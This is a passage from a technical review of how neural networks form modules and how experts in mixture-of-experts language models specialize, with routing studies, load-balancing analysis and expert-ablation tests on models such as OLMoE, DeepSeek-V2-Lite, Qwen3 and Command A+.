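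Jarvis and colleagues analyzed a task with eight objects that differ in size, shape and color. The network receives these three features along with the object's position. It has to output a response unique to the object and the turns that lead to it, which depend only on the features. But the position also identifies the object, so the network can compute the turns from the features, the position or a mixture of both.

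The choice affects how well the network handles new objects. A network that used only the features could learn the turns for all eight objects from three examples, provided that none of the three is redundant. Three random objects meet this condition 57% of the time, and four do 91% of the time. A network that used the position would need to see all eight.

The team worked out exactly how linear networks with one hidden layer learn this task by gradient descent from small random weights. An undivided network always learns to use a mixture of the features and the position. With a position signal of strength 1, their equations imply that the trained network takes 8/9 of its answer about a turn from the features and 1/9 from the position. Giving the turns a separate module doesn't prevent this if the module still receives the position. Only a complete division does, with one module connecting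 the features to the turns and another connecting the position to the unique response. If the first module also has to produce any of the unique responses, it learns a mixture again.

So the guarantee holds only if the designer already knows which inputs and outputs belong together. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to detect the color red. If many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris, it may learn to respond to the Ferrari logo instead. Correlated inputs also reduced specialization in Béna and Goodman's networks, where no position signal was involved.

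Jarvis and colleagues also tested nonlinear image networks on rows of three handwritten digits, which form numbers from 0 to 999. The networks had to label each digit separately and also assign the whole number to one of 1,000 classes. In a single network, learning the whole-number labels interfered with learning the digits. When each kind of label had its own stack of layers, the digit labels had almost no error on either training or test images. Both stacks received the same image, so dividing the outputs was enough for the digit labels to generalize in this case. It may have helped that the image contained no separate code for the whole number.

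Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, asked when a network can recover modules from data without anyone telling it how to divide the task. They used a "teacher" network whose modules are sets of weights. Each task mixes a few of these sets in its own proportions:

W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

Here Θ₁ to Θ_M are the modules, and most of the proportions z are zero in any one task. A "student" network of the same form learns from the teacher's inputs and outputs. It doesn't receive the proportions and has to infer its own for each task. The theorem says that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also be able to solve every new combination of the modules, if three main conditions hold:

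- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The training tasks connect all the modules, with no group that appears only in isolation from the rest.
- The student has no more modules or hidden neurons than the teacher.

The least obvious requirement is that the training tasks connect all the modules. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student has trained on every module, but will probably fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. The order of a network's hidden neurons is arbitrary, so the student may learn modules 1 to 3 with one order and modules 4 to 6 with another. Adding module 1 to module 6 then mixes up weights that belong to different neurons. Training tasks that combine 3 with 4 fix this by forcing all six modules to share one order.

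The limit on size matters because a student with more modules than training tasks could use one module per task and learn nothing about what the tasks share. In the team's simulations, students matched the teacher's modules well when the tasks were connected, but less well when the students were too large. The halves of Béna and Goodman's networks also specialized more when they were smaller. This is awkward for designers, who rarely know how many modules a real task needs and often prefer spare capacity.

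Even when every condition holds, the student recovers the teacher's modules only up to a linear transformation. Its first module might be Θ₁ + Θ₂ and its second Θ₁ − Θ₂. If a task needs 0.6 of Θ₁ and 0.7 of Θ₂, the student can get the same result with 0.65 of its first module and −0.05 of its second. It can solve any new combination this way, yet removing either of its modules would damage both tasks that need only Θ₁ and tasks that need only Θ₂. This is the same sum-and-difference problem as in the car example, so good performance on new combinations doesn't prove that each module has a separate function.

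The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a student that already fits the training tasks perfectly, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such a student. Mittal and colleagues' networks had the right number of modules and unlimited data, but still usually fell short of the correct division.

### Making mixed signals costly

Designers can also change what training rewards, so that equally accurate solutions no longer have equal loss. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) did this with random noise. Their networks had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and four outputs, with no built-in modules. Each output was a separate nonlinear function of one input. A network could solve the task with four separate channels, or it could mix the inputs in its early layers and undo the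 mixing later.

With ordinary training, the networks mixed the inputs, and they still did when the researchers added equally strong noise to every neuron. But when the noise grew with a neuron's activity, the connections separated into four clusters, one for each function.

For a network with one hidden layer, the average error that the noise adds is

σ² Σ W_jk² |h_k|^α

where h_k is the activity of hidden neuron k, W_jk is its weight toward output j, σ is the strength of the noise, and α determines how strongly the noise depends on activity. If α is 0, the activity drops out and only the sum of squared weights remains. Rotating the signals among the neurons doesn't change this sum, so mixing costs nothing. This is also why the usual penalty on squared weights doesn't produce modules. If α is 1 or 2, the cost depends on which neurons are active for which inputs, and separate channels became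 the cheaper solution in the nonlinear networks. A linear network with α = 2 stayed mixed, so the noise was not sufficient without nonlinear neurons.

Too much noise made the outputs less accurate, so Qian and colleagues turned the formula into a penalty added to the loss in place of noise. The penalty also produced separate channels. It worked well with ReLU neurons but not with the tanh or sigmoid functions, whose outputs level off. The number of training examples it needs for the modules to appear grows exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task.

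## What do experts in standard mixture-of-experts models specialize in?

Experts in standard MoE models specialize mostly in narrow features of text, such as a type of word, a closing bracket or a family of chemical suffixes. They specialize only weakly in subjects like law or biology, and one expert often handles several unrelated features. "Standard" here means that developers trained the whole model end to end on ordinary text and gave the experts no role except to share the load. Studies of these models can seem to contradict one another, mainly because they measure different things.

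### From Shazeer to OLMoE

Early reports were mixed. In 2017, Shazeer's team noticed experts that specialized by syntax and meaning. In 2022, Zoph and colleagues examined which words went to which expert in their ST-MoE models. According to Lasy and colleagues, the degree of specialization varied so much that it was hard to interpret.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts specialized by subject. They ran text from The Pile, a large public collection, through the model and counted how often the router chose each expert in the first, middle and last layers. The counts were very similar for scientific papers from ArXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of mathematics problems differed slightly, probably because they were computer-generated and covered little of natural language.

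Mixtral's router did respond to syntax. It always sent the indentation in code to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. It also sent consecutive tokens to the same expert more often than chance. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24–28% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choices.

The developers of OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts in each layer, found more specialization by subject than in Mixtral. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that OLMoE's developers did not examine the causes in detail. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral is the exception because of "sparse upcycling", in which every expert starts as a copy of the same trained feed-forward network.

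If Mixtral's experts started as copies, they have since diverged. *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (Liu, 2026) measured how each expert's output responds to small changes in its input. On a scale where 1 means the same response and 0 means no relation, the average similarity between two experts was 0.03 to 0.09, even though the inputs they received partly overlapped. But two large random matrices would also score about 0, so the low scores rule out duplicate experts but don't show that the experts divide the work between them.

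### How load balancing spreads a subject over many experts

Part of the reason for the weak sorting by subject is the load-balancing loss. Developers add it to prevent the collapse that Shazeer's team described, in which a few experts get all the training. They also want to save time, because experts often sit on different chips and one overloaded expert delays the others. The usual formula is

L_balance = N Σ f_i P_i, summed over all N experts

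where f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i and P_i is the average probability that the router's softmax gives to expert i. If each token goes to one expert, the loss is 1 when the load is even, and N when a fully confident router sends every token to the same expert. The share f_i is a count and has no useful slope, so training acts through P_i. The slope with respect to P_i is N f_i, which means that the busiest experts get the strongest push downward.

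The effect depends on which tokens developers count together. During training, each chip processes a micro-batch of a few sequences, often all from one field. Many training programs compute the loss for each micro-batch separately and average the results. Suppose a layer has four experts and a fully confident router that sends each token to one of them. One micro-batch contains computer code and another contains the same amount of legal text.

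| Routing | Loss on code | Loss on legal text | Average of the two | Loss on both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code to experts 1 and 2, law to experts 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Each text spread evenly over all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Routing tokens to experts by subject doubles the load-balancing loss if the loss is computed separately for each micro-batch. It doesn't increase the loss computed over the whole batch, because the overall load is even.

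Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods in models with up to 43 billion parameters. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, whereas many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics with whole-batch balancing. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, few of which were also among the most used for code.

Whole-batch balancing also improved the models' performance. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, counting tokens over 512 sequences instead of 4 raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 41.6% to 43.5%. When the team balanced over a random sample of the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch, prediction improved almost as much, so the gain came mostly from the variety of the text rather than from the steadier counts that a larger sample gives.

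A model that switched to whole-batch balancing after a tenth of its training got only a little over half of the improvement in prediction, which suggests that routing patterns settle early. The team acknowledges that its evidence for specialization is mainly how often the router selected each expert.

*φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* goes further and aims for balance over the whole population of training text instead of any one batch. But a looser balancing rule doesn't guarantee that each subject gets its own experts. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares training on prediction alone, training with a load-balancing loss, and training with a loss that directly rewards sending each task to its own expert. Only the task-routing loss produced a clear match between tasks and experts. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases,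 so the prediction loss did little to favor giving each task its own expert.

### Why similar tokens go to the same experts

A router sorts tokens by the similarity of their vectors. It computes each expert's score by multiplying and adding, so a small change in the vector changes the scores only slightly. In the four-expert example from the first section, the token (2, 1) went to experts 2 and 4, and the nearby token (2.1, 0.9) would too. Tokens with distant vectors can also go to the same experts. The vector (5, 4) is far from (2, 1), but its scores are −1.5, 5, −1 and 4, so it also goes to experts 2 and 4.

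Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick proved a version of this rule and confirmed it in five MoE models. They also compared whole texts, 100 from the ordinary web and 100 mathematical. Texts with more similar vectors used more similar experts, and pairs of one web and one mathematical text had less similar vectors than pairs of the same kind. Texts from different fields can therefore use different experts even though the router has no separate mechanism for recognizing fields. Context also affects which experts a word uses. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about daily life or programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

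Each expert adapts to the tokens the router sends it. When a token with vector x goes to an expert, back-propagation changes both the router's row for that expert and the expert's input weights by multiples of x. The row and the expert therefore accumulate traces of the same tokens, which *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) calls geometric coupling. In OLMoE and two other models, tokens with higher router scores produced stronger responses inside the chosen expert.

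The three researchers then tested whether the experts' work depends on this shared direction. They kept OLMoE's choice of experts fixed and removed the router's direction from the chosen experts' inputs. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction. They also replaced the learned router with a simple rule. Each expert keeps a running average of the vectors it has received, and each new token goes to the experts whose averages are most similar to it. A one-billion-parameter model with this rule was only modestly worse at predicting text than one with a learned router. Much of what a router learns may therefore be a summary of each expert's past tokens.

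The load-balancing loss interferes with this coupling. The probability P_i comes from a softmax over all experts, so every token changes every row of the router, including the rows of experts that don't process it. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models from the same starting values, one with the loss and one with a small bias added to the scores of underused experts instead. The bias balances the load without directly changing the router's rows. The average similarity between two rows was about 0.6 with the loss and between 0.13 and 0.32 without it. The model with the loss also had a second penalty on the router's scores, so the balancing loss may not account for the whole difference.

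Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a related explanation for the damage from micro-batch balancing. They write each token's vector as μ + ξ, where μ is what all the tokens in a batch share and ξ is what distinguishes each token. The load is close to even only if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score, so the balancing loss trains the router to ignore μ. In a micro-batch of legal text, μ would include the fact that the text is about law. The next micro-batch has a different μ, so the router may never learn the directions that separate subjects.

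However, two texts can have similar meanings without having similar vectors. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition math problems through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of these experts, about the same as one model's solutions to two different problems. Each model's way of writing seems to affect routing at least as much as the problem does.

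Routing can also change between reading and writing. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon were routed to nearly identical experts while the model was reading them, but the routing diverged once it began to answer. The researchers suspect that the last layers were already preparing the standard opening of the model's answers. They found no similar overlap in ERNIE-4.5-21B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

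A router also doesn't always send a token to the experts that would process it best. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried other combinations of the same number of experts in four MoE models. When a model was confident about the next token, the router's ranking of the combinations predicted their performance well. On the uncertain tokens that decide hard reasoning problems, the ranking did not predict performance, and there were consistently better combinations than the one the router chose. Training computes the prediction loss using only the chosen experts, so it never compares them with the alternatives.

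### Shared experts and the "standing committee"

Text on any subject uses grammar and common words. If each expert has to learn these, it has less capacity to specialize. DeepSeek therefore added shared experts to its models, which process every token regardless of what the router chooses. They are supposed to learn the common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialize.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined whether routed experts specialize in models with and without shared experts. They sorted the 57 MMLU subjects into nine fields, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each field and layer, they averaged the router's weights and listed the highest-weighted experts, taking as many as the model uses per token. They measured the overlap between two fields by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least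 one list.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts | Mean overlap | Lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Two lists of eight experts that share seven have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78. An average overlap of 0.87 therefore means that two fields usually had the same top eight experts or differed by only one. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would typically share just one expert.

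The team calls the most consistent of these experts a "standing committee". To qualify, an expert had to be on the list for more than 80% of the fields, with a rank that was high on average and varied little. In the nine layers the team highlights, committees had two to five members and received 30% to 70% of the routing weight. Words like "which", "suppose" and "the" often went to committee members in several fields, while technical terms were spread over many experts.

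The 70% figure is only slightly above an equal split. It comes from a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite in which the committee has four members. The model uses six experts per token, so any four of them would receive 67% if the weights were equal. Most of the other committees also received close to an equal share. The result shows that the same experts lead in every field, but not that they dominate the other active experts.

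The measured overlap may be too high, because the team by default recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. If every prompt ends with the same words, such as "Answer:", that token will have a similar vector in every field, and the model's next task, choosing a letter, is also the same. The text of a chemistry question may still have used quite different experts from the text of a history question. This concern is realistic, because gpt-oss-20b's routing in late layers was nearly identical for unrelated prompts.

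As a check, the team ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages and again found small committees with large shares. But in the 14 layers for which the paper lists both committees, only 8 of the 32 members from the exam questions were also members for the web texts. About one would match by chance, so some experts are general. Many of the others seem to have been general only across exam questions.

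Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs its committees. They masked the committee in one layer at a time, gave its weight to the remaining experts, and repeated the exam.

| Committee masked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The damage is severe, but the team acknowledges that the test had no random control. Masking other experts with equally large weights might have done the same harm. A control is especially important because Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts from early and middle layers of OLMoE with little effect on its predictions. Guessing among four options would give 25% correct answers, so a model that had only forgotten its facts should have done better than 12%. The masking probably disrupted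 the way the model gives answers.

The study gives no sign that DeepSeek's shared experts achieved their purpose, since its routed experts overlapped as much as those in the two models without shared experts. But the three models differ in size, training data and balancing method. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without shared experts.

### Narrow operations and unrelated features

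Studies of single experts find much more specialization than studies of subjects. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) ranked passages by the size of each expert's contribution to its layer, which is the expert's output multiplied by the router's weight. They gave the top 20 passages for each expert to a language model, which wrote a one-sentence description of what the expert does. In a separate call, the model tested the description on ten passages where the expert was active and ten where it was not.

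Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. Many were very specific:

- An expert in OLMoE's last layers closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language of scientific papers.
- Another OLMoE expert completes chemical and biological terms from suffixes such as "-amine" and "-ase".
- An expert in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.
- One of the few experts with a broader subject handles legal and patent documents.

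To check the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences that should activate a target expert and make it promote a particular word. In tests of 30 OLMoE experts, the target was usually the largest contributor to that word or among the top eight. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The test is better evidence that the descriptions predict routing than that they capture what the experts do.

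They also tested whether experts focus on broad or narrow topics, without relying on written descriptions. They divided the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of related words and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. Part of this gap is mathematical, because merging groups can only hide differences. Still, an expert for a whole subject should have stood out even with ten groups, and the differences there were small.

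Lasy and colleagues got less tidy results when they studied what predicts the router's choice of expert. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down each token's vector into a few active features from a dictionary of many thousands. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as "medical conditions". For each expert, the team took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

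An expert with one coherent subject should have its 20 features in a single cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, so they are more coherent than chance but far from having one subject. A target of one cluster is rather strict, since a genuine medical expert's features might fall into separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and diseases. But that wouldn't explain why one expert responded to both instructions in the C programming language and names of herbs and spices.

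Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such combinations. First, text contains far more kinds of features than a layer has experts, so some features have to share an expert. Features that rarely occur together interfere less when they share one, so C code and herbs may be a better combination than two kinds of code. Second, balancing within small batches spreads the tokens of one subject across experts, and each expert has to fill up with tokens from other subjects.

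### Do these findings conflict?

Most of the findings can be true of the same expert. Imagine one that handles the word "the", closing brackets in LaTeX and names of herbs. It will be active in all nine MMLU fields, because "the" occurs in all of them. If its largest outputs come on LaTeX brackets, a description based on those will call it a bracket expert. A list of its features will fall into three clusters. The studies differ in what they count:

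| Study | What it examines | Tokens it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Groups of experts, by field | Last token of each question, by default | Nearly the same experts in every field |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Experts used by whole texts | All tokens | Similar vectors use similar experts |
| Herbst and colleagues | Single experts | Tokens with the largest outputs | One narrow operation |
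| Lasy and colleagues | Single experts | All tokens sent to the expert | Several unrelated features |

The choice of tokens explains much of the gap between the two studies of single experts. Lasy and colleagues rescored Herbst and colleagues' method on passages from everything the router sends to an expert, with 15 active and 85 inactive passages. The average score for OLMoE fell to 0.31, and 19% of the descriptions scored zero because they were too narrow. A description can thus fit the passages that activate an expert most strongly and still miss most of what the router sends it. The original test was also easier, because always answering "active" gives an F1 score of 0.67 with ten active and ten inactive passages, but only 0.26 with 15 and 85.

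The evidence on whether experts specialize by subject is harder to reconcile. Qiu and colleagues found clear differences between subjects after whole-batch balancing, and the published version of *Demons in the Detail* says Alibaba's Qwen3 MoE models use this method. Yet in the committee study, Qwen3-30B-A3B had the same mean overlap between subjects as the other two models. But it also had the lowest single overlap, 0.53, so its routing may depend more on the subject in some layers. Repeating the committee study with all tokens would show how much of the disagreement comes from measuring only the last one.

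Researchers also disagree about whether experts are coherent modules. Herbst and colleagues think that an expert is a good unit for understanding a model, while Lasy and colleagues think that most experts combine unrelated functions. Both could be partly right if inputs that look unrelated need the same operation. An expert for C instructions and herbs would then have one function, but a list of its inputs could not show this. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

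## Does removing experts show that they own a skill?

Removing experts can show that a model relies on them for a skill, but it rarely shows that they serve only that skill. In June 2026, Salomone and colleagues removed six groups of experts from Command A+, a large MoE model. Only the Arabic group passed their strictest test. For three of the other groups, the conclusion depended on which text or measure the researchers used.

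### How the Command A+ test worked

Command A+ has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them per token. Each layer has one shared expert and 128 others, from which the router picks eight for each token. Cohere's announcement, *Introducing Command A+* (2026), lists 48 supported languages.

Salomone's team first ran labeled sample texts through the model and recorded how much weight the router gave each expert. For each of six abilities, they picked the 16 experts that the router weighted most heavily on that kind of text compared with other text, and called the group a family. Three families were for languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and three for capabilities (mathematics, code and general reasoning). The team preregistered the families, fixing each one and its supposed ability before removing any experts, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

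The team removed a family by setting its router scores to minus infinity in every layer. The router then picked the next-best experts, so each token still used eight. The team measured harm mainly by the rise in loss. A rise of 1 divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

A family had to meet two requirements to count as a module:

- The on-target harm had to be larger than the average harm from removing 16 random experts plus two standard deviations.
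- The selectivity ratio could be at most one third.

The team applied these requirements in two ways. The point rule uses the measured averages. The conservative rule also allows for chance in the choice of test items. For this rule, the team resampled the items many times and calculated a 95% interval for each harm. A family passes only if it meets the requirements using the low end of the interval for on-target harm and the high end for off-target harm.

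### One clear module out of six

| Family | On-target harm (95% interval) | Random-removal limit | Largest off-target harm | Ratio | Point rule | Conservative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | Fail | Fail |
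| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | – | – | Fail | Fail |

Removing the model's Arabic family of experts made it about as uncertain about the next Arabic token as if it were choosing among 49 equally likely options, up from 8. The removal harmed English only a quarter as much.

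Spanish passed the point rule by 0.002 and code missed it by 0.009, so slightly different data could have produced two or four passes instead of three. Spanish failed the conservative rule, which required the harm to Arabic from removing the Spanish family to be below 0.41, a third of 1.23. That harm was 0.43 even before allowing for chance. The mathematics family had the lowest ratio, but it also failed because both of its harms were small. The interval for the harm to general reasoning extended above 0.11, a third of the low estimate for the harm to mathematics.

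The off-target column compares languages only with other languages, and capabilities only with other capabilities, so Arabic's ratio doesn't show that removing the Arabic family spares mathematics.

The one-third bar may also be too strict for some families, because it doesn't subtract the harm that random removal would do. Removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, which is within the random-removal limit of 0.64. Spanish may therefore have failed because removing experts easily harms Arabic in this model, not because the model uses the Spanish experts for Arabic. The harm to general reasoning from removing the mathematics family (0.08) was also within the random-removal limit (0.19).

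### The same experts, different verdicts

The language results above come from Wikipedia articles. On passages from FLORES-200, a collection of translated texts, the Spanish family looked clearly selective. The Spanish and Arabic families share two experts, but the team did not test whether these explain the harm to Arabic on Wikipedia.

The conclusion about mathematics changed when the team measured correct answers instead of the loss. Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and by 11 points on a general exam, a ratio of 0.69. Salomone and colleagues suggest that both tests require the same reasoning, while predicting the text of a short answer does not. However, they used only 25 mathematics problems and 80 exam questions, so the drops amount to about four problems and nine exam questions.

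Removing the code family did not change how many of 60 programming problems the model solved, but it raised the loss by 1.29 on the text of such problems and by 0.62 on the text of mathematics problems. The code experts clearly help the model process this text, but 60 problems are too few to show whether the model can program equally well without them.

The team had run the main test on a compressed version of the model that stores most parameters with 4 bits each. When they repeated it on the 16-bit version, again only Arabic passed the conservative rule. Spanish now also failed the point rule, by 0.015.

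### How far to trust the test

As a positive control, the team applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also has 128 experts per layer and uses eight. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had reported that this model uses separate experts for languages and for tasks. Salomone's team also found this separation, with an average overlap of 0.60 between the top experts for two languages and 0.19 between those for a language and a task. In Command A+, the overlaps were 0.49 and 0.40. These routing results show that the method can find separate families of experts where they exist, but not that those families would pass the ablation test.

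The test had no negative control, such as a model known to have no modules, so nobody knows how often it would pass a family by mistake. The random-removal limits are also rough, because they come from about ten random draws. The results cover only one main model.

The way the families are defined may also be a problem. The paper identifies experts by number (the Spanish and Arabic families share 30 and 86), and the team masked a family in every layer, which suggests that each family consists of the same 16 numbers throughout the network. But experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated, so a family defined this way would include many experts that have little to do with its ability and miss others that matter. This could make real specialization look less selective.

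### Does routing reveal which experts matter?

Salomone's team used routing to choose the families, although routing statistics did not reliably predict an expert's importance in the tests by Engmann and colleagues. A test can also miss an effect because it is too weak, so Engmann's team repeated theirs using the weight the router gave each expert on the token in question, instead of an average over many texts. In the last layer of OLMoE, removing the highest-weighted expert did more damage than removing the lowest-weighted one, by 0.23 standard deviations, so the test could detect an effect of that size. It detected none in the other two models, but it could have missed smaller effects.

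The damage in OLMoE's last layer was also uneven across tokens. Removing seven of the eight active experts there raised the loss by less than 0.02 for the median token, but by more than 2.6 for the worst-affected 5% of tokens. So an expert can look unimportant on average and still be essential for a few tokens.

These results also bear on pruning, in which engineers delete experts to make a model smaller. They often delete the experts with the lowest routing statistics, and the smaller models work well. Engmann and colleagues think this is because the early layers are so redundant that deleting almost any of their experts would work. They didn't test models with few experts, such as Mixtral, or the retraining that usually follows pruning.

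Masking up to 32 of the experts most widely used across abilities in Command A+ lowered accuracy on the general exam by only about 11 points. Masking the much smaller "standing committee" in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite did far more damage, perhaps because the router could not pick replacements there.

### Experts for single languages

In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how often the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B picked each expert in ten languages. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of the total. They then masked one language's exclusive experts in five early, middle or late layers and tested the model on grade-school mathematics problems in eight languages. The table shows some of the early-layer results, in percentage points of accuracy lost.

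| Experts masked | Loss in that language | Loss in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Bengali | 31.2 | 20.4 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| German | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| English | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Spanish | 0.4 | 6.0 |

When the team masked the Bengali experts, the other seven languages lost only 2.7 points on average, but the experts look less selective when judged by the loss in Swahili, which gives a selectivity ratio of 0.65. Swahili lost accuracy whichever language's experts the team masked, so its accuracy may just be easy to disrupt. The study didn't mask random experts as a control, which could have settled this. The Swahili experts had a better ratio, 0.25, based on the 12.0 points Bengali lost when the team masked them.

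Masking experts in the late layers separated the languages much more cleanly. Chen's team told the model to write in a particular language and measured how often it did. Masking the French experts reduced this rate from 90.8% to 13.1% for French, but by only 1.4 points for Spanish. The model still solved French mathematics problems about as well as before, but usually answered in another language. Masking the German experts, however, also reduced the share of Chinese mathematics problems answered in Chinese, from 95.2% to 68.4%.

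Masking experts in the middle layers had little effect, except on Swahili. Chen and colleagues conclude that these layers work the same way for all languages. That may be right, but the middle layers also have fewer exclusive experts, so the team masked fewer of them there.

Bandarkar and colleagues boosted experts instead of removing them. They found the middle-layer experts that three models used especially often on English mathematics problems, and raised those experts' router scores while the models solved problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points, whereas boosting or suppressing random experts generally made the models worse. This is some evidence that the experts help with mathematics in any language. But the team tuned the intervention for each model, which may account for part of these small gains.

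### Does language separate more cleanly than reasoning?

Salomone and colleagues suggest that experts separate surface properties of text more cleanly than they separate computations. Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, which a router can easily detect, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share some steps.

Script alone can't explain the results. Chinese also has its own script, but its family had a ratio of 0.59, the worst of the five families with a ratio. French and Spanish use the same script, yet Qwen3's late-layer experts for French barely affected Spanish. Those experts seem to have a distinct function, controlling which language the model writes in. Command A+ also has a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and Cohere reports a 20% efficiency gain for Arabic. Salomone's team did not test whether the tokenizer helps explain why Arabic stood out.

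A study of single neurons, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), gives the suggestion more support. The team tested six language models on 46 tasks in four domains. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the team selected the 0.1% of neurons estimated to affect the answer most. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from the other question in the pair and measured how much accuracy fell on each of the other tasks.

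| Domain of the selected neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Language separated most cleanly, but formal reasoning also separated well. The language tasks tested grammar, such as matching a verb to its subject, which is a computation rather than a surface property like script. The off-target figures are averages, so one task could be badly affected without the average showing it, as happened with Swahili in the Bengali average. Han and colleagues also counted arithmetic, logic and code as one domain, so any mixing of mathematics and code, like that in Command A+, would count as harm within the domain.

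Ablating whole experts rather than individual neurons may explain some of the remaining difference, since Zhou and colleagues found neurons for different kinds of text mixed within the same experts. On average, though, 66–83% of the neurons that were important for only one kind of text were in just 13–23% of the experts. Ablating both individual neurons and whole experts in the same model would show how much of the mixing comes from the experts' boundaries and how much from reasoning itself.

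## Do experts keep a role given to them through training data?

Experts mostly stay best at the domain they trained on, especially if the rest of the network stays frozen during that training. But they often learn more than the domain they are named for, and training them together afterwards can change which experts the network uses for a domain. Language adapters, small added modules each named for a language, have kept to their roles much less reliably.

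### One expert per domain

The direct method is to sort the training text by domain and give each domain its own expert. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) used eight domains, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. Every feed-forward layer had eight experts, and during training all of a document's tokens went to the expert that matched its domain label. The attention layers trained on text from all eight domains.

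Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, made three copies of the language model Llama-2 7B and trained them separately, one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then merged the copies into one MoE model. Each copy's feed-forward layers became an expert, the original model's feed-forward layers became a fourth, and they averaged the attention weights.

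*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for organizations to contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each data owner starts from the same public model and builds a version with two experts, one of them frozen. The owner trains only the other expert and its row in the router. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen one, the new experts can also work together after merging, without any joint training. The merged model averaged 46.7 on 24 tasks, compared with 38.8 for a version whose experts were trained without the frozen one.

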